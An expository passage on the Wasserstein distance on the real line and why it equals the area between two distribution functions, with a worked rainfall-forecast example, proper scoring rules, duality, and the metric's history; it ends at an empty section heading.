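# The Wasserstein distance on the real line and the area between distribution functions

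## Distribution functions, quantiles and scores

The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. When the distributions describe a single number, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the load at which a beam fails, this distance equals the area between their cumulative distribution functions. Engineers call this area the area validation metric and use it to check simulation models against measurements. Squaring the gap between the functions before adding it up gives the Cramér distance. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which meteorologists use to grade forecasts, is a special case of the Cramér distance. These measures can favor different forecasts even though their formulas are similar.

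### From a forecast to a curve

A point forecast gives a single number for a quantity, while a probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over its possible values. Weather services commonly produce such a distribution by running a model many times. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combines 50 perturbed runs with one unperturbed control run, out to 15 days, according to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*. Forecasters then get the probability of an event by counting the runs in which it occurs. In an example from ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability*, 34% of the runs have at least 2 mm of rain in 12 hours, so the probability of that much rain is 34%. According to the same guidance, the count should not be taken too literally, because with so few runs an event that occurs in none of them may still deserve a probability of 1 or 2%.

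Such a forecast is awkward to check because it is a distribution while the observation is a number, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) pointed out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. We cannot simply subtract one from the other, so we put both into the same form.

The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives the probability F(x) that a quantity is at most x. It never decreases, and it rises from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. It jumps at any single value that has positive probability and is flat across any interval that has none. Every distribution on the real line has a CDF, which determines it completely, but some distributions have no density. A rainfall forecast, for instance, puts positive probability on exactly zero, where an ordinary density does not exist. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery,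 2005) gives this as a reason to define scores in terms of CDFs instead.

A single observation y can also be treated as a distribution, the point mass δ_y, which puts all its probability on y. Its CDF is 0 below y and 1 from y onward. A forecast with no uncertainty is a point mass too. The natural way to represent k observations is the empirical distribution, which gives each data point probability 1/k. Its CDF at x is the share of observations that are at most x, so it is a step function that rises by 1/k at each data point (or by 2/k where two coincide). An ensemble of equally weighted model runs has a CDF of the same form.

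The quantile function maps a probability to a value, the reverse of the CDF. For a level u between 0 and 1, it returns the smallest x with F(x) at least u. At u = 0.5 this is a median. The definition needs "smallest" and "at least" because, when F is a step function, the equation F(x) = u may have no solution or an interval of solutions.

### Four forecast values and four observations

Suppose a forecast gives probability 1/4 to each of the values 1, 2, 6 and 10, and the observations turn out to be 3, 4, 5 and 8. These could be millimeters of rain from four model runs and four rain gauge readings. Let F be the CDF of the forecast and G the CDF of the observations. Each is a step function that rises by 1/4 at each of its four values.

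| Range of x | F(x), forecast | G(x), observations |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| from 1 to just under 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| from 2 to just under 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| from 3 to just under 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| from 4 to just under 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| from 5 to just under 6 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| from 6 to just under 8 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| from 8 to just under 10 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 10 and above | 1 | 1 |

Between 1 and 4 the forecast curve is above the data's curve, because half of the forecast's probability is on values below anything that occurred. Between 8 and 10 it is below the data's curve, because a quarter of the forecast's probability is on 10, a value that did not occur. A forecast that is too spread out typically has a curve above the data's on the left and below it on the right.

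The forecast's quantile function equals 1 at levels up to 1/4, then 2 up to 1/2, 6 up to 3/4 and 10 up to 1. For the observations, the corresponding values are 3, 4, 5 and 8. The quantile function of a staircase thus runs through the data in increasing order. The exact wording of the definition matters when F(x) equals a level over a whole interval or never equals it. F(x) equals 1/2 everywhere from 2 to just under 6, and the quantile at level 1/2 is 2. F(x) never equals 0.6, and the quantile at that level is 6, where F jumps past 0.6.

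The two means are 4.75 and 5, so the forecast would look nearly perfect if we compared only the means. Climate scientists long worked in roughly this way, comparing a model's global mean temperature with the observed one. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, describe a growing consensus for comparing the whole distribution of model output with that of the data.

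### One outcome or a whole record

Checking a forecast can mean two different things. A weather service issues a new distribution every day, and the evaluator scores each one against the single outcome for that day, then averages the scores. A climate model supplies one distribution for a long period, and the evaluator compares it with the empirical distribution of all observations from that period. The example with four values on each side is of the second kind.

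Comparing forecasters by pooling their daily forecasts can be badly misleading. Gneiting and colleagues give an example in which nature draws a number μ each day from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the right distribution every day. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. A "sign-biased" forecaster issues a normal distribution with mean −μ and variance 1, and so predicts low values on days when high ones are likely. Averaged over many days, each forecaster's distributions match the distribution of the outcomes, a property Gneiting and colleagues call marginal calibration. Comparing the pooled distributions therefore cannot distinguish the ideal forecaster from the sign-biased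 one, but scoring the forecasts day by day can.

The empirical distribution of a single observation is a point mass, so any measure of the difference between two distributions also gives a score for one forecast and one outcome, though not necessarily a good score.

### Scores that an honest forecaster can trust

A scoring rule assigns a number S(F, y) to a forecast F when the outcome is y. Some authors treat the number as a reward. Most recent work treats it as a penalty, so lower scores are better (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

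A scoring rule can look sensible and still reward dishonest forecasts. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines paying a friend for a weather forecast, with a payment equal to the probability the friend gave to the weather that occurred. Suppose the friend believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Reporting these probabilities earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 on average, while announcing 100% sun earns 0.70 on average, because it pays 1 on sunny days and nothing otherwise. In general, the expected payment is an average of the announced probabilities, weighted by the friend's real beliefs, so the friend maximizes it by putting all the probability on the most likely outcome.

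The remedy goes back to Brier in 1950, whom Waghmare and Ziegel credit as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The Brier score takes the announced probability of each kind of weather, subtracts 1 if that weather came and 0 if it did not, squares the results and adds them up. If the announced probabilities are x₁, x₂, x₃ and the forecaster's beliefs are p₁, p₂, p₃, the expected penalty works out as

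(x₁ − p₁)² + (x₂ − p₂)² + (x₃ − p₃)² + 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²).

Only the first three terms depend on the announcement, and they vanish only when it matches the forecaster's beliefs. In the weather example, the expected penalty is 0.46 for the honest forecast and 0.60 for the claim of certain sun.

Let S(F, Q) be the expected penalty of the forecast F when the outcome comes from the distribution Q. The scoring rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(F, Q) for every F and Q, so that no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if equality holds only for F = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

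Scores for forecasts of a number can have the same problem. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) discusses an early attempt to improve on the squared error by adding the forecast's variance as a penalty. The score is (y − μ)² + σ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the forecast. It can favor a forecast that understates the uncertainty, even though it resembles the sum of squared bias and variance. If the outcome has mean 5 and variance 4, the honest forecast scores 4 + 4 = 8 on average, while a forecast of exactly 5 with no uncertainty scores 4. Gneiting and Raftery found the same defect in a criterion of this form that statisticians were using to choose between models.

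A proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best score on average, but real forecasts are all more or less wrong, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. One reason is that some rules ignore how far a forecast was from the outcome. Suppose there are three ordered categories, light, moderate and heavy rain, and heavy rain falls. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation of the scoringrules software package, notes that the Brier score gives the same penalty to a forecaster who was certain of light rain as to one who was certain of moderate rain, although moderate was closer. The CRPS, which is also strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, takes these distances into account.

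### Divergences and metrics

A divergence compares two whole distributions. It is a function d(F, G) that is never negative and is zero when F and G are the same. Every proper scoring rule with finite expected penalties gives a divergence, called its score divergence. This is S(F, Q) − S(Q, Q), the expected penalty of F when the truth is Q minus the expected penalty of Q itself, so it is the average extra penalty for forecasting F instead of Q. In the weather example it is 0.60 − 0.46 = 0.14, which equals the sum of the squared errors in the three probabilities, 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1².

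A metric has to meet stricter conditions, which *Ranking IPCC Models Using the Wasserstein Distance* (2020) lists as axioms. It must be zero only when the two distributions are equal, it must be the same in both directions, and it must obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The squared difference between two means is a divergence but not a metric. It is zero for any two distributions with equal means, however much they differ otherwise. It also violates the triangle inequality, since for distributions with means 0, 1 and 2, the value between the first and third is 4, while the values between the first and second and between the second and third add up to 2.

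By the triangle inequality, two models' distances from the data cannot differ by more than the distance between the models. Ranking models against one record, however, does not require a metric. It matters more that the true distribution scores best on average against k observations, a property that Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call k-propriety. They also warn that modelers often use the term "validation metrics" for measures that are not metrics in the mathematical sense.

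The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the best-known divergence that is not a metric. It is the score divergence of the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability or density at the outcome. For discrete distributions with probabilities f and g, it is the sum of f log(f/g). It changes when f and g are swapped, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that adding the two directions restores symmetry but generally not the triangle inequality. It is also infinite whenever f is positive somewhere that g is zero (*The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching*, 2026).

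The sum compares the two probabilities at one value at a time, so it reflects how likely each outcome is but not how close together the outcomes are. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) gives this limitation as the reason researchers turned to the Wasserstein distance. With forecast values of 1, 2, 6 and 10 and observations of 3, 4, 5 and 8, the sum is infinite, and it would still be infinite if every observation were 0.01 or 1,000 away from the nearest forecast value.

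## The Wasserstein distance as a least cost of moving probability

Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the values are. We can think of the forecast as earth of total weight 1, piled along the line wherever the forecast puts probability, and the distribution of the observations as holes that hold the same total amount. Moving a weight m over a distance d costs m × d, and the Wasserstein distance is the least total cost of filling the holes.

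### Couplings and their costs

A coupling of two distributions F and G is a joint distribution of a pair (X, Y) in which X has distribution F and Y has distribution G. It fully specifies how to move probability from F to G, because the probability of a pair (x, y) is the amount moved from x to y. For the forecast values 1, 2, 6 and 10 and the observations 3, 4, 5 and 8, a coupling is a table of non-negative numbers with four rows and four columns, in which every row and every column adds up to 1/4. The table with 1/16 in every cell makes X and Y independent, so it moves equal shares of each forecast value's probability to all four observations.

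The cost of a coupling is the expected distance E|X − Y|, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost:

W1(F, G) = inf E|X − Y|,

where the infimum (the greatest lower bound) runs over all couplings of F and G. On the real line some coupling always reaches it. The example shows how much the choice of coupling matters.

| Coupling | Distances moved | Average distance | Root of the average squared distance |
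|---|---|---|---|
| 1→3, 2→4, 6→5, 10→8 | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| 1→4, 2→3, 6→5, 10→8 | 3, 1, 1, 2 | 1.75 | 1.94 |
| independent | 1 to 7 | 3.50 | 4.03 |
| 1→8, 2→5, 6→4, 10→3 | 7, 3, 2, 7 | 4.75 | 5.27 |

The first row matches the smallest forecast value with the smallest observation, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. No coupling costs less than 1.75, so W1 = 1.75 mm, half the cost of the independent coupling.

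A coupling of F and G need not describe how forecasts and outcomes actually occurred together. Suppose the four forecast values were single-number forecasts for four days, and the outcomes on those days were 8, 5, 4 and 3. The actual pairing is then the last row of the table, and its cost of 4.75 is the forecaster's mean absolute error. W1 is the least cost over all couplings, including this one, so W1 between the pooled forecasts and the pooled outcomes cannot exceed the mean absolute error. It can be much smaller, as it is here, because pooling ignores which forecast belonged to which day.

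If one of the distributions is a point mass δ_y, there is only one coupling, because all the probability has to move to y. So W1(F, δ_y) = E|X − y|, where X has distribution F. In the example, the distance from the forecast to an observation of 5 mm is (4 + 3 + 1 + 5)/4 = 3.25 mm. The distance between two point masses δ_x and δ_y is |x − y|.

### Higher orders and finite means

The Wasserstein distance of order p, for any p of at least 1, charges for the p-th power of the distance and takes the root at the end:

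W_p(F, G) = (inf E|X − Y|^p)^(1/p).

The root gives the result the same units as the quantity, such as millimeters. In the example, W2 = √((4 + 4 + 1 + 4)/4) = √3.25, or about 1.80. W_p never falls as p rises, because higher powers give more weight to the longest moves. W1 and W2 are close here only because the four moves are nearly equal. If the forecast value 10 were 30, the last move would be 22, and W1 would rise to 6.75 and W2 to about 11.1. Vershik, in *Kantorovich metric*, considers order 1 more physically meaningful and order 2 much more convenient for technical and geometric work.

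W1 can be infinite. It is finite if E|X| and E|Y| are both finite, because |X − Y| is at most |X| + |Y|, so E|X − Y| is at most E|X| + E|Y| under every coupling. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with tails so heavy that its mean does not exist, is infinitely far from every point mass. Every Cauchy forecast is therefore at the same infinite distance from a single observation, however good the forecast is. W1 can still be finite when the means do not exist. For example, two Cauchy distributions that differ by a shift of 1 are at distance 1. For the distance of order p, the corresponding sufficient condition is that both distributions have a finite p-th moment, E|X|^p. A forecast with a finite mean and an infinite variance is at a finite distance from any observation under W1 and at an infinite distance under W2.

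### Why sorted matching is cheapest

Suppose two equal loads of earth at x < x′ must fill two holes at y < y′. The crossed plan sends x to y′ and x′ to y, and the uncrossed plan sends x to y and x′ to y′. If moves to the right are positive and moves to the left are negative, the crossed moves are y′ − x, the largest of the four possible moves, and y − x′, the smallest. The uncrossed moves, y − x and y′ − x′, lie between these two and have the same sum. When p is at least 1, the cost |d|^p is a convex function of the move d, meaning that its graph never bends downward. The total cost of two moves with a given sum is therefore never higher when the moves are closer together, so uncrossing never raises the cost.

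At order 1, sorting the moves may leave the cost unchanged. In the example, 1→4 and 2→3 cost 3 + 1, and the sorted moves 1→3 and 2→4 cost 2 + 2. All of these moves go to the right, where |d| is linear, so the total cost depends only on the sum of the displacements. With squared distances the costs are 10 and 8. Similarly, a row of ten books can be shifted one book's width to the right by moving every book one width or by carrying the leftmost book ten widths to the other end. The total distance is 10 either way, but the totals of the squared distances are 10 and 100. The best plan at order 1 is often not unique, but the sorted plan is always among the best.

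The argument for two loads extends to k equal loads and k equal holes. Any one-to-one pairing that is not sorted contains a crossed pair, and uncrossing it reduces the number of crossed pairs without raising the cost. After finitely many uncrossings, the pairing is sorted and costs no more than the original. Plans that split loads do no better. By a theorem of Birkhoff, every such plan is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings, and its cost is the same average of their costs, so at least one pairing costs no more than the plan. González-Sanz, in *Mass transportation theory*, treats the one-to-one problem for particles in any number of dimensions, where finding the best assignment is hard, and notes that sorting solves it for squared distances on the line.

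For distributions in general, sorting means matching equal levels of the quantile functions. Draw a level u evenly between 0 and 1, and let X and Y be the quantiles of F and G at that level. This coupling is optimal for every order p, which gives the formula

W_p(F, G)^p = ∫ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|^p du, with u running from 0 to 1.

For order 1, this integral is also the area between the two CDFs. The formula also works when the two sides have different numbers of points, in which case some loads split. Suppose there were only three observations, 3, 5 and 8, each with probability 1/3. The forecast's load at 1 goes to 3, leaving room for 1/12 in the hole there. The load at 2 fills that room and sends its remaining 1/6 to 5. The load at 6 sends 1/6 to 5 and 1/12 to 8, and the load at 10 goes to 8. The cost is 2/4 + 1/12 + 3/6 + 1/6 + 2/12 + 2/4, or about 1.92.

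The formula also shows that W1 is a metric on the distributions with a finite mean. W1 is symmetric, it is zero only if the quantile functions agree, and the triangle inequality holds at each level u and therefore for the integral. The formula depends on the order of the real line, and points in a plane have no such order. Vershik knows of no explicit formula in two or more dimensions.

### The largest disagreement about an expected value

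W1 has a second definition in which nothing moves. Let f be a function whose slope is at most 1, which means that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y| for all x and y. For any such function and any coupling,

E f(X) − E f(Y) = E[f(X) − f(Y)] ≤ E|X − Y|.

The left side depends only on F and G, so every function of slope at most 1 gives a lower bound on the cost of every coupling. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem adds that the best lower bound equals the lowest cost:

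W1(F, G) = sup (E f(X) − E f(Y)),

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all functions f of slope at most 1.

One can read f as a list of prices. A contractor charges f(x) to take away a unit of earth at x and pays back f(y) on delivering it at y. The customer would carry the earth instead if the contractor charged more than that would cost, so f(x) − f(y) cannot exceed |x − y|. The contractor's total income therefore cannot exceed the cost of the customer's cheapest plan, and by the theorem, suitable prices bring it arbitrarily close to that cost.

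In the example, f(x) = |x − 4| is the best choice. Its mean is (3 + 2 + 2 + 6)/4 = 3.25 over the forecast values and (1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5 over the observations. The difference is 1.75, which equals the cost of the sorted plan, so no coupling has a lower cost. Vershik states that, in general, a plan is optimal exactly when some function of slope at most 1 falls by the full distance along every move of the plan. Here f falls from 3 to 1 on the move from 1 to 3, from 2 to 0 on the move from 2 to 4, from 2 to 1 on the move from 6 to 5, and from 6 to 4 on the move from 10 to 8. The plan in the second row of the table also meets this condition.

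The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both have slope at most 1, which gives

W1(F, G) ≥ |E X − E Y|.

The distance is never smaller than the difference between the means. In the example, the distance is 1.75 but the means differ by only 0.25, because the forecast's low and high errors nearly cancel in the mean. The distance equals the difference between the means when all the moves of the sorted plan go in the same direction.

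The dual form also shows what W1 means to someone who uses a forecast. Suppose that a farmer's loss depends on the rainfall and changes by at most $100 per millimeter. Dividing the loss by 100 gives a function of slope at most 1, so the expected loss under the forecast differs from the expected loss under the observed distribution by at most 100 × 1.75 = $175, whatever the shape of the loss. A loss of $100 for each millimeter away from 4 mm reaches this limit, with an expected loss of $325 under the forecast and $150 under the observations. If the loss is $100 per millimeter of rain, the expected losses are $475 and $500, and the error is only $25. W1 gives the error for the least favorable loss, and many users will have smaller errors.

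Suppose the farmer chooses among several actions, each with a loss that changes by at most $100 per millimeter, and picks the one with the lowest expected loss under the forecast. Under the observed distribution, the expected loss of that action can be up to $175 higher than under the forecast, and that of the action that is actually best can be up to $175 lower. The farmer's choice is therefore at most $350 worse on average than the best one.

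The limited rate is essential. If a ditch overflows at 9 mm and does $1,000 of damage, forecasts of exactly 8.99 mm and exactly 9.01 mm are 0.02 mm apart under W1, but their losses differ by $1,000. A forecast can therefore have a small W1 error and still be far off on the probability of crossing a threshold.

### A distance with many inventors

In 1781, Gaspard Monge asked how to carry soil from excavations to embankments at the least total cost, requiring all the soil at one place to go to a single destination. Some problems have no solution under that rule. For example, earth heaped at 5 cannot fill holes at 3 and 7 unless the heap may split. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* explains that couplings remove this restriction.

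The distance on the real line came from statistics. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Wasserstein metric*, Corrado Gini defined it for discrete data in 1914 while introducing a "simple index of dissimilarity." He also gave the sorted formula for empirical distributions at orders 1 and 2. Tommaso Salvemini proved the formula for discrete distributions in 1943, and Giorgio Dall'Aglio proved it in general in 1956. Maurice Fréchet studied the distance as a metric in 1957. He disliked solving a new minimization problem for every way of measuring the gap between X and Y, so he proposed using the sorted coupling in each case.

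Soviet planners came to the problem through freight transport. Wikipedia's *Transportation theory (mathematics)* names A. N. Tolstoi, who published a paper in 1930 on minimizing the distance that cargo travels, as one of the first to study it mathematically. Leonid Kantorovich, a founder of linear programming, put it in general form. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics dates his metric to 1940, while Vershik dates the first publication of the transport problem to a 1942 note, which included the dual problem and the test for an optimal plan. Kantorovich pointed out the link to Monge only in a later note. Vershik recalls that a paper Kantorovich wrote with his pupil Gavurin appeared only in 1949, long after they had finished it, because Soviet censors held up work that touched on economics. According to *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007), another pupil, G. Sh. Rubinshtein, explained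 in the spring of 1957 how the 1942 theorem becomes a duality between probability distributions and functions of limited slope. He and Kantorovich published the result in 1958.

The distance is usually named after Leonid Vasershtein, who used the order-1 version in a 1969 paper on Markov processes that describe large systems of automata. Rüschendorf, in *Wasserstein-metric* (1998), traces the term "Vasershtein distance" to a 1970 paper by Roland Dobrushin on random fields, and adds that English-speaking authors turned the Russian name into "Wasserstein." Colin Mallows used the order-2 distance in 1972 to prove a central limit theorem, and after Peter Bickel and David Freedman built on this work in 1981, statisticians often called it the Mallows metric. Donald Ornstein rediscovered the distance in ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behavior of dynamical systems, and called it the d-bar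 metric. In computer science, Peleg, Werman and Rom used it to compare grayscale images in 1989. Jorge Stolfi suggested the name "earth mover's distance" in 1994, and Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas published it in 1998.

Whether "Wasserstein" is a fair name is still disputed. Vershik, who knew Kantorovich and Rubinshtein well, calls it the Kantorovich or transportation metric and complains that he spent years explaining that many supposedly new metrics were special cases of it. Rüschendorf thought "Gini–Dall'Aglio–Kantorovich–Vasershtein–Mallows metric" might be historically correct but preferred the neutral "minimal L_p-metric." *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* accepts "Wasserstein" as convenient and standard, but notes that it stands for a longer line of work. Kantorovich has the strongest claim to the distance on general spaces and to the duality, but Gini had the distance on the real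 line a quarter of a century earlier.

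## Why this cost equals the area between the distribution functions

On the real line we can find the Wasserstein distance without examining any coupling, because

W1(F, G) = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx,

where x runs over the whole line. The right side is the area between the two CDFs, the engineers' area validation metric. The proof comes from a change of viewpoint. Instead of following each load of earth along its route, we stand at one point of the line and measure how much earth passes.

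### What passes a given point

A number t is a threshold between two values x and y if x ≤ t < y or y ≤ t < x. For example, the thresholds between 1 and 3 are the numbers from 1 up to but not including 3. The thresholds between x and y form an interval whose length is |x − y|, the distance between the two values.

Now take any coupling (X, Y) of F and G. For each threshold t, let R(t) = P(X ≤ t < Y) be the probability that moves rightward past t, and let L(t) = P(Y ≤ t < X) be the probability that moves leftward past it. Averaging the length of the thresholds between X and Y gives

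E|X − Y| = ∫ [R(t) + L(t)] dt.

We may swap the average and the integral because nothing here is negative.

R and L depend on the coupling, but their difference does not. Before the move, the probability at or to the left of t is F(t), and after the move it is G(t). The net flow to the right past t is therefore

R(t) − L(t) = F(t) − G(t).

The sum of two non-negative numbers is at least as large as the absolute value of their difference, so R(t) + L(t) ≥ |F(t) − G(t)| at every t. Integrating over t shows that the cost of every coupling is at least the area between the CDFs.

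It remains to show that some coupling costs no more than the area. The quantile coupling does this by setting X = F⁻¹(U) and Y = G⁻¹(U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Because F⁻¹(u) is the smallest x with F(x) ≥ u, F⁻¹(u) ≤ t exactly when u ≤ F(t), and the same holds for G. So X ≤ t < Y exactly when G(t) < U ≤ F(t), which has probability R(t) = max(F(t) − G(t), 0). By the same argument, L(t) = max(G(t) − F(t), 0). Probability therefore moves across each t in at most one direction, so R(t) + L(t) = |F(t) − G(t)| and the cost equals the area. The argument does not assume finite means, and if the area is infinite, every coupling has infinite cost.

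The proof also shows exactly how much the cost of any coupling exceeds the minimum. Since R + L = |R − L| + 2 min(R, L), the cost is the area plus twice the integral of the smaller of the two flows. In the running example, the pairing with the highest cost is 1→8, 2→5, 6→4 and 10→3. It moves probability in both directions everywhere from 3 to 8. The smaller flow is 1/4 from 3 to 4, 1/2 from 4 to 5 and 1/4 from 5 to 8, so its integral is 1.5. The formula gives a cost of 1.75 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.75, which matches the cost found earlier. Any plan that never moves probability in both directions across the same point is optimal at order 1, as is the case for the unsorted plan with 1→4 and 2→3.

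### The area of the running example

For the forecast values 1, 2, 6 and 10 and the observations 3, 4, 5 and 8, both CDFs are constant between neighboring values, so the area between them consists of rectangles.

| Range of x | Width | F − G | Area | Signed area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
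| 5 to 6 | 1 | −1/4 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | 2 | −1/4 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | 1.75 | 0.25 |

The total area is 1.75 mm, the cost of the sorted plan. The last column keeps the sign of F − G, and its total is the difference between the means, 5 − 4.75 = 0.25. The signed area equals the difference between the means for any two distributions with finite means. If we count rightward moves as positive and leftward moves as negative, the average move is E Y − E X, which equals ∫ [F(t) − G(t)] dt by the threshold argument.

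The area where the forecast's CDF lies above the observations' CDF is 1.00, and the area where it lies below is 0.75. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of these areas, 1.75, and the difference between the means is their difference, 0.25.

### The same area in horizontal slices

At order 1, the quantile formula from the previous section is the integral of |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| over the levels u from 0 to 1. This integral is the area between the graphs of F and G, computed with horizontal slices instead of vertical ones. A point at position t and height u lies between the two curves if u is at most one of F(t) and G(t) and greater than the other. By the equivalence used in the proof, this happens exactly when t lies between the two quantiles at level u. The vertical slice at t therefore has length |F(t) − G(t)|, and the horizontal slice at u has length |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|.

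In the example there are four horizontal slabs, each 1/4 high, which run from 1 to 3, from 2 to 4, from 5 to 6 and from 8 to 10. Their areas are 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, again 1.75 in total. Each slab is one move of the sorted plan. Its height is the probability moved and its length is the distance. Lu (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy*, uses this picture to explain why the area equals the transport cost. The vertical strips do not correspond to single moves. The strip from 2 to 3, for example, is 1/2 high because two moves cross it, the one from 1 to 3 and the one from 2 to 4.

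Horizontal and vertical slicing give the same value only at order 1. A higher power inside the integral gives extra weight to long slices, and the long horizontal slices are generally in different places from the tall vertical ones.

### The copula version, and who proved what

Many statisticians write the proof in terms of copulas. A copula is the joint CDF of two quantities that are each uniform between 0 and 1. By a theorem of Abe Sklar, every coupling of F and G has a joint CDF of the form C(F(x), G(y)) for some copula C. The probability that X and Y are both at most t is then C(F(t), G(t)), so the total flow past t in both directions is

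F(t) + G(t) − 2C(F(t), G(t)).

No copula exceeds min(u, v), and u + v − 2 min(u, v) = |u − v|, so the area is a lower bound on the cost. The quantile coupling reaches this bound because its copula is min(u, v). The smallest copula, max(u + v − 1, 0), pairs high levels with low ones and gives the largest cost. De Angelis and Gray (2021), in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*, plot the flow for a normal distribution with mean 15 and variance 1 and a uniform distribution between 12 and 16, varying the copula's correlation parameter from −1 to 1. The area under the flow curve is smallest at 1, where it equals W1, and largest at −1.

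Dall'Aglio proved the quantile formula in 1956, three years before Sklar introduced copulas. According to Abdellatif, Kuchling and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distance in terms of the comonotonicity copula*, Dall'Aglio knew of neither copulas nor Wasserstein metrics. The usual reference for the area formula is Vallander's short note *Calculation of the Wasserstein distance between probability distributions on the line* (1973), which treats only order 1. Abdellatif and colleagues find the order-1 result in both Dall'Aglio's and Vallander's work.

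### Cases with a short formula

If F is at least as large as G everywhere, the signed area and the area are the same, so

W1(F, G) = E Y − E X.

When two CDFs do not cross, W1 therefore equals the difference between the means of the distributions. Adding 2 mm to every value of a forecast puts it 2 mm from the original. Two exponential distributions with means of 3 mm and 5 mm are also 2 mm apart, even though one is not a shifted copy of the other, because the CDF of the one with the smaller mean is higher at every positive x. Conversely, if W1 equals the difference between finite means, one of the two signed areas must be zero, so the curves do not cross. Two different distributions with the same mean must therefore have CDFs that cross.

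De Angelis and Gray also consider a stronger case, in which every value of X lies below every value of Y. Then |X − Y| is always Y − X, so every coupling costs the difference between the means. For example, if the forecast values are 1 and 2 and the observations are 5 and 9, one pairing has moves of 4 and 7 and the other has moves of 8 and 3, and both cost 5.5 on average. When the ranges overlap but the CDFs do not cross, the sorted plan still costs the difference between the means, but other plans may cost more.

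For a point mass δ_y, the CDF jumps from 0 to 1 at y. The area between this CDF and F consists of the area under F to the left of y and the area between F and 1 to the right of y. The first is the average amount by which X falls short of y, and the second is the average amount by which X exceeds y. Their sum is E|X − y|, the cost of the only coupling. For the four-value forecast and an observation of 5 mm, the left part is 0.25 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.75 and the right part is 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5, which add up to the 3.25 mm found earlier.

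Normal distributions have a closed form because their quantile functions differ only in location and scale. The quantile of a normal distribution at level u is its mean plus its standard deviation times z(u), where z(u) is the quantile of the standard normal distribution. Let m be the absolute difference between the two means and s the absolute difference between the two standard deviations. By the symmetry of the normal distribution, the quantile formula becomes

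W1 = E|m + sZ|,

where Z is standard normal. The expected value of m + sZ is m, and taking the absolute value adds twice the average size of its negative part. That part arises when Z is below −m/s, and its average size is sφ(m/s) − mΦ(−m/s), where Φ and φ are the CDF and the density of the standard normal distribution. Since Φ(−m/s) = 1 − Φ(m/s), we get

W1 = m(2Φ(m/s) − 1) + 2sφ(m/s).

Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024) give this formula in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* and illustrate their work with the normal distributions N(1, 2²) and N(0, 1). Here m = s = 1, so the distance is 0.683 + 0.484 = 1.167. The CDFs cross at −1, and to the left of that point the wider distribution has the higher CDF. The difference in means, 1, is the area to the right of the crossing minus the area to the left. The distance is the sum of the two areas, so it exceeds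 1 by twice the left area, which is about 0.083.

If the standard deviations are equal, the formula reduces to W1 = m. If the means are equal, it reduces to s√(2/π), or about 0.80s. W1 depends on the difference between the standard deviations, not their ratio, so forecasts with standard deviations of 1 mm and 2 mm are as far apart as forecasts with 10 mm and 11 mm, provided that each pair has equal means. The expression E|m + sZ| also applies to other symmetric families whose members differ only in location and scale, with Z following the family's standard distribution. There is usually no such formula for distributions from different families, but the area is easy to integrate numerically. Resin and colleagues get a distance of 0.128 between the uniform distribution from −1.6 to 1.6 and the standard normal distribution.

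### Computing the distance from samples and histograms

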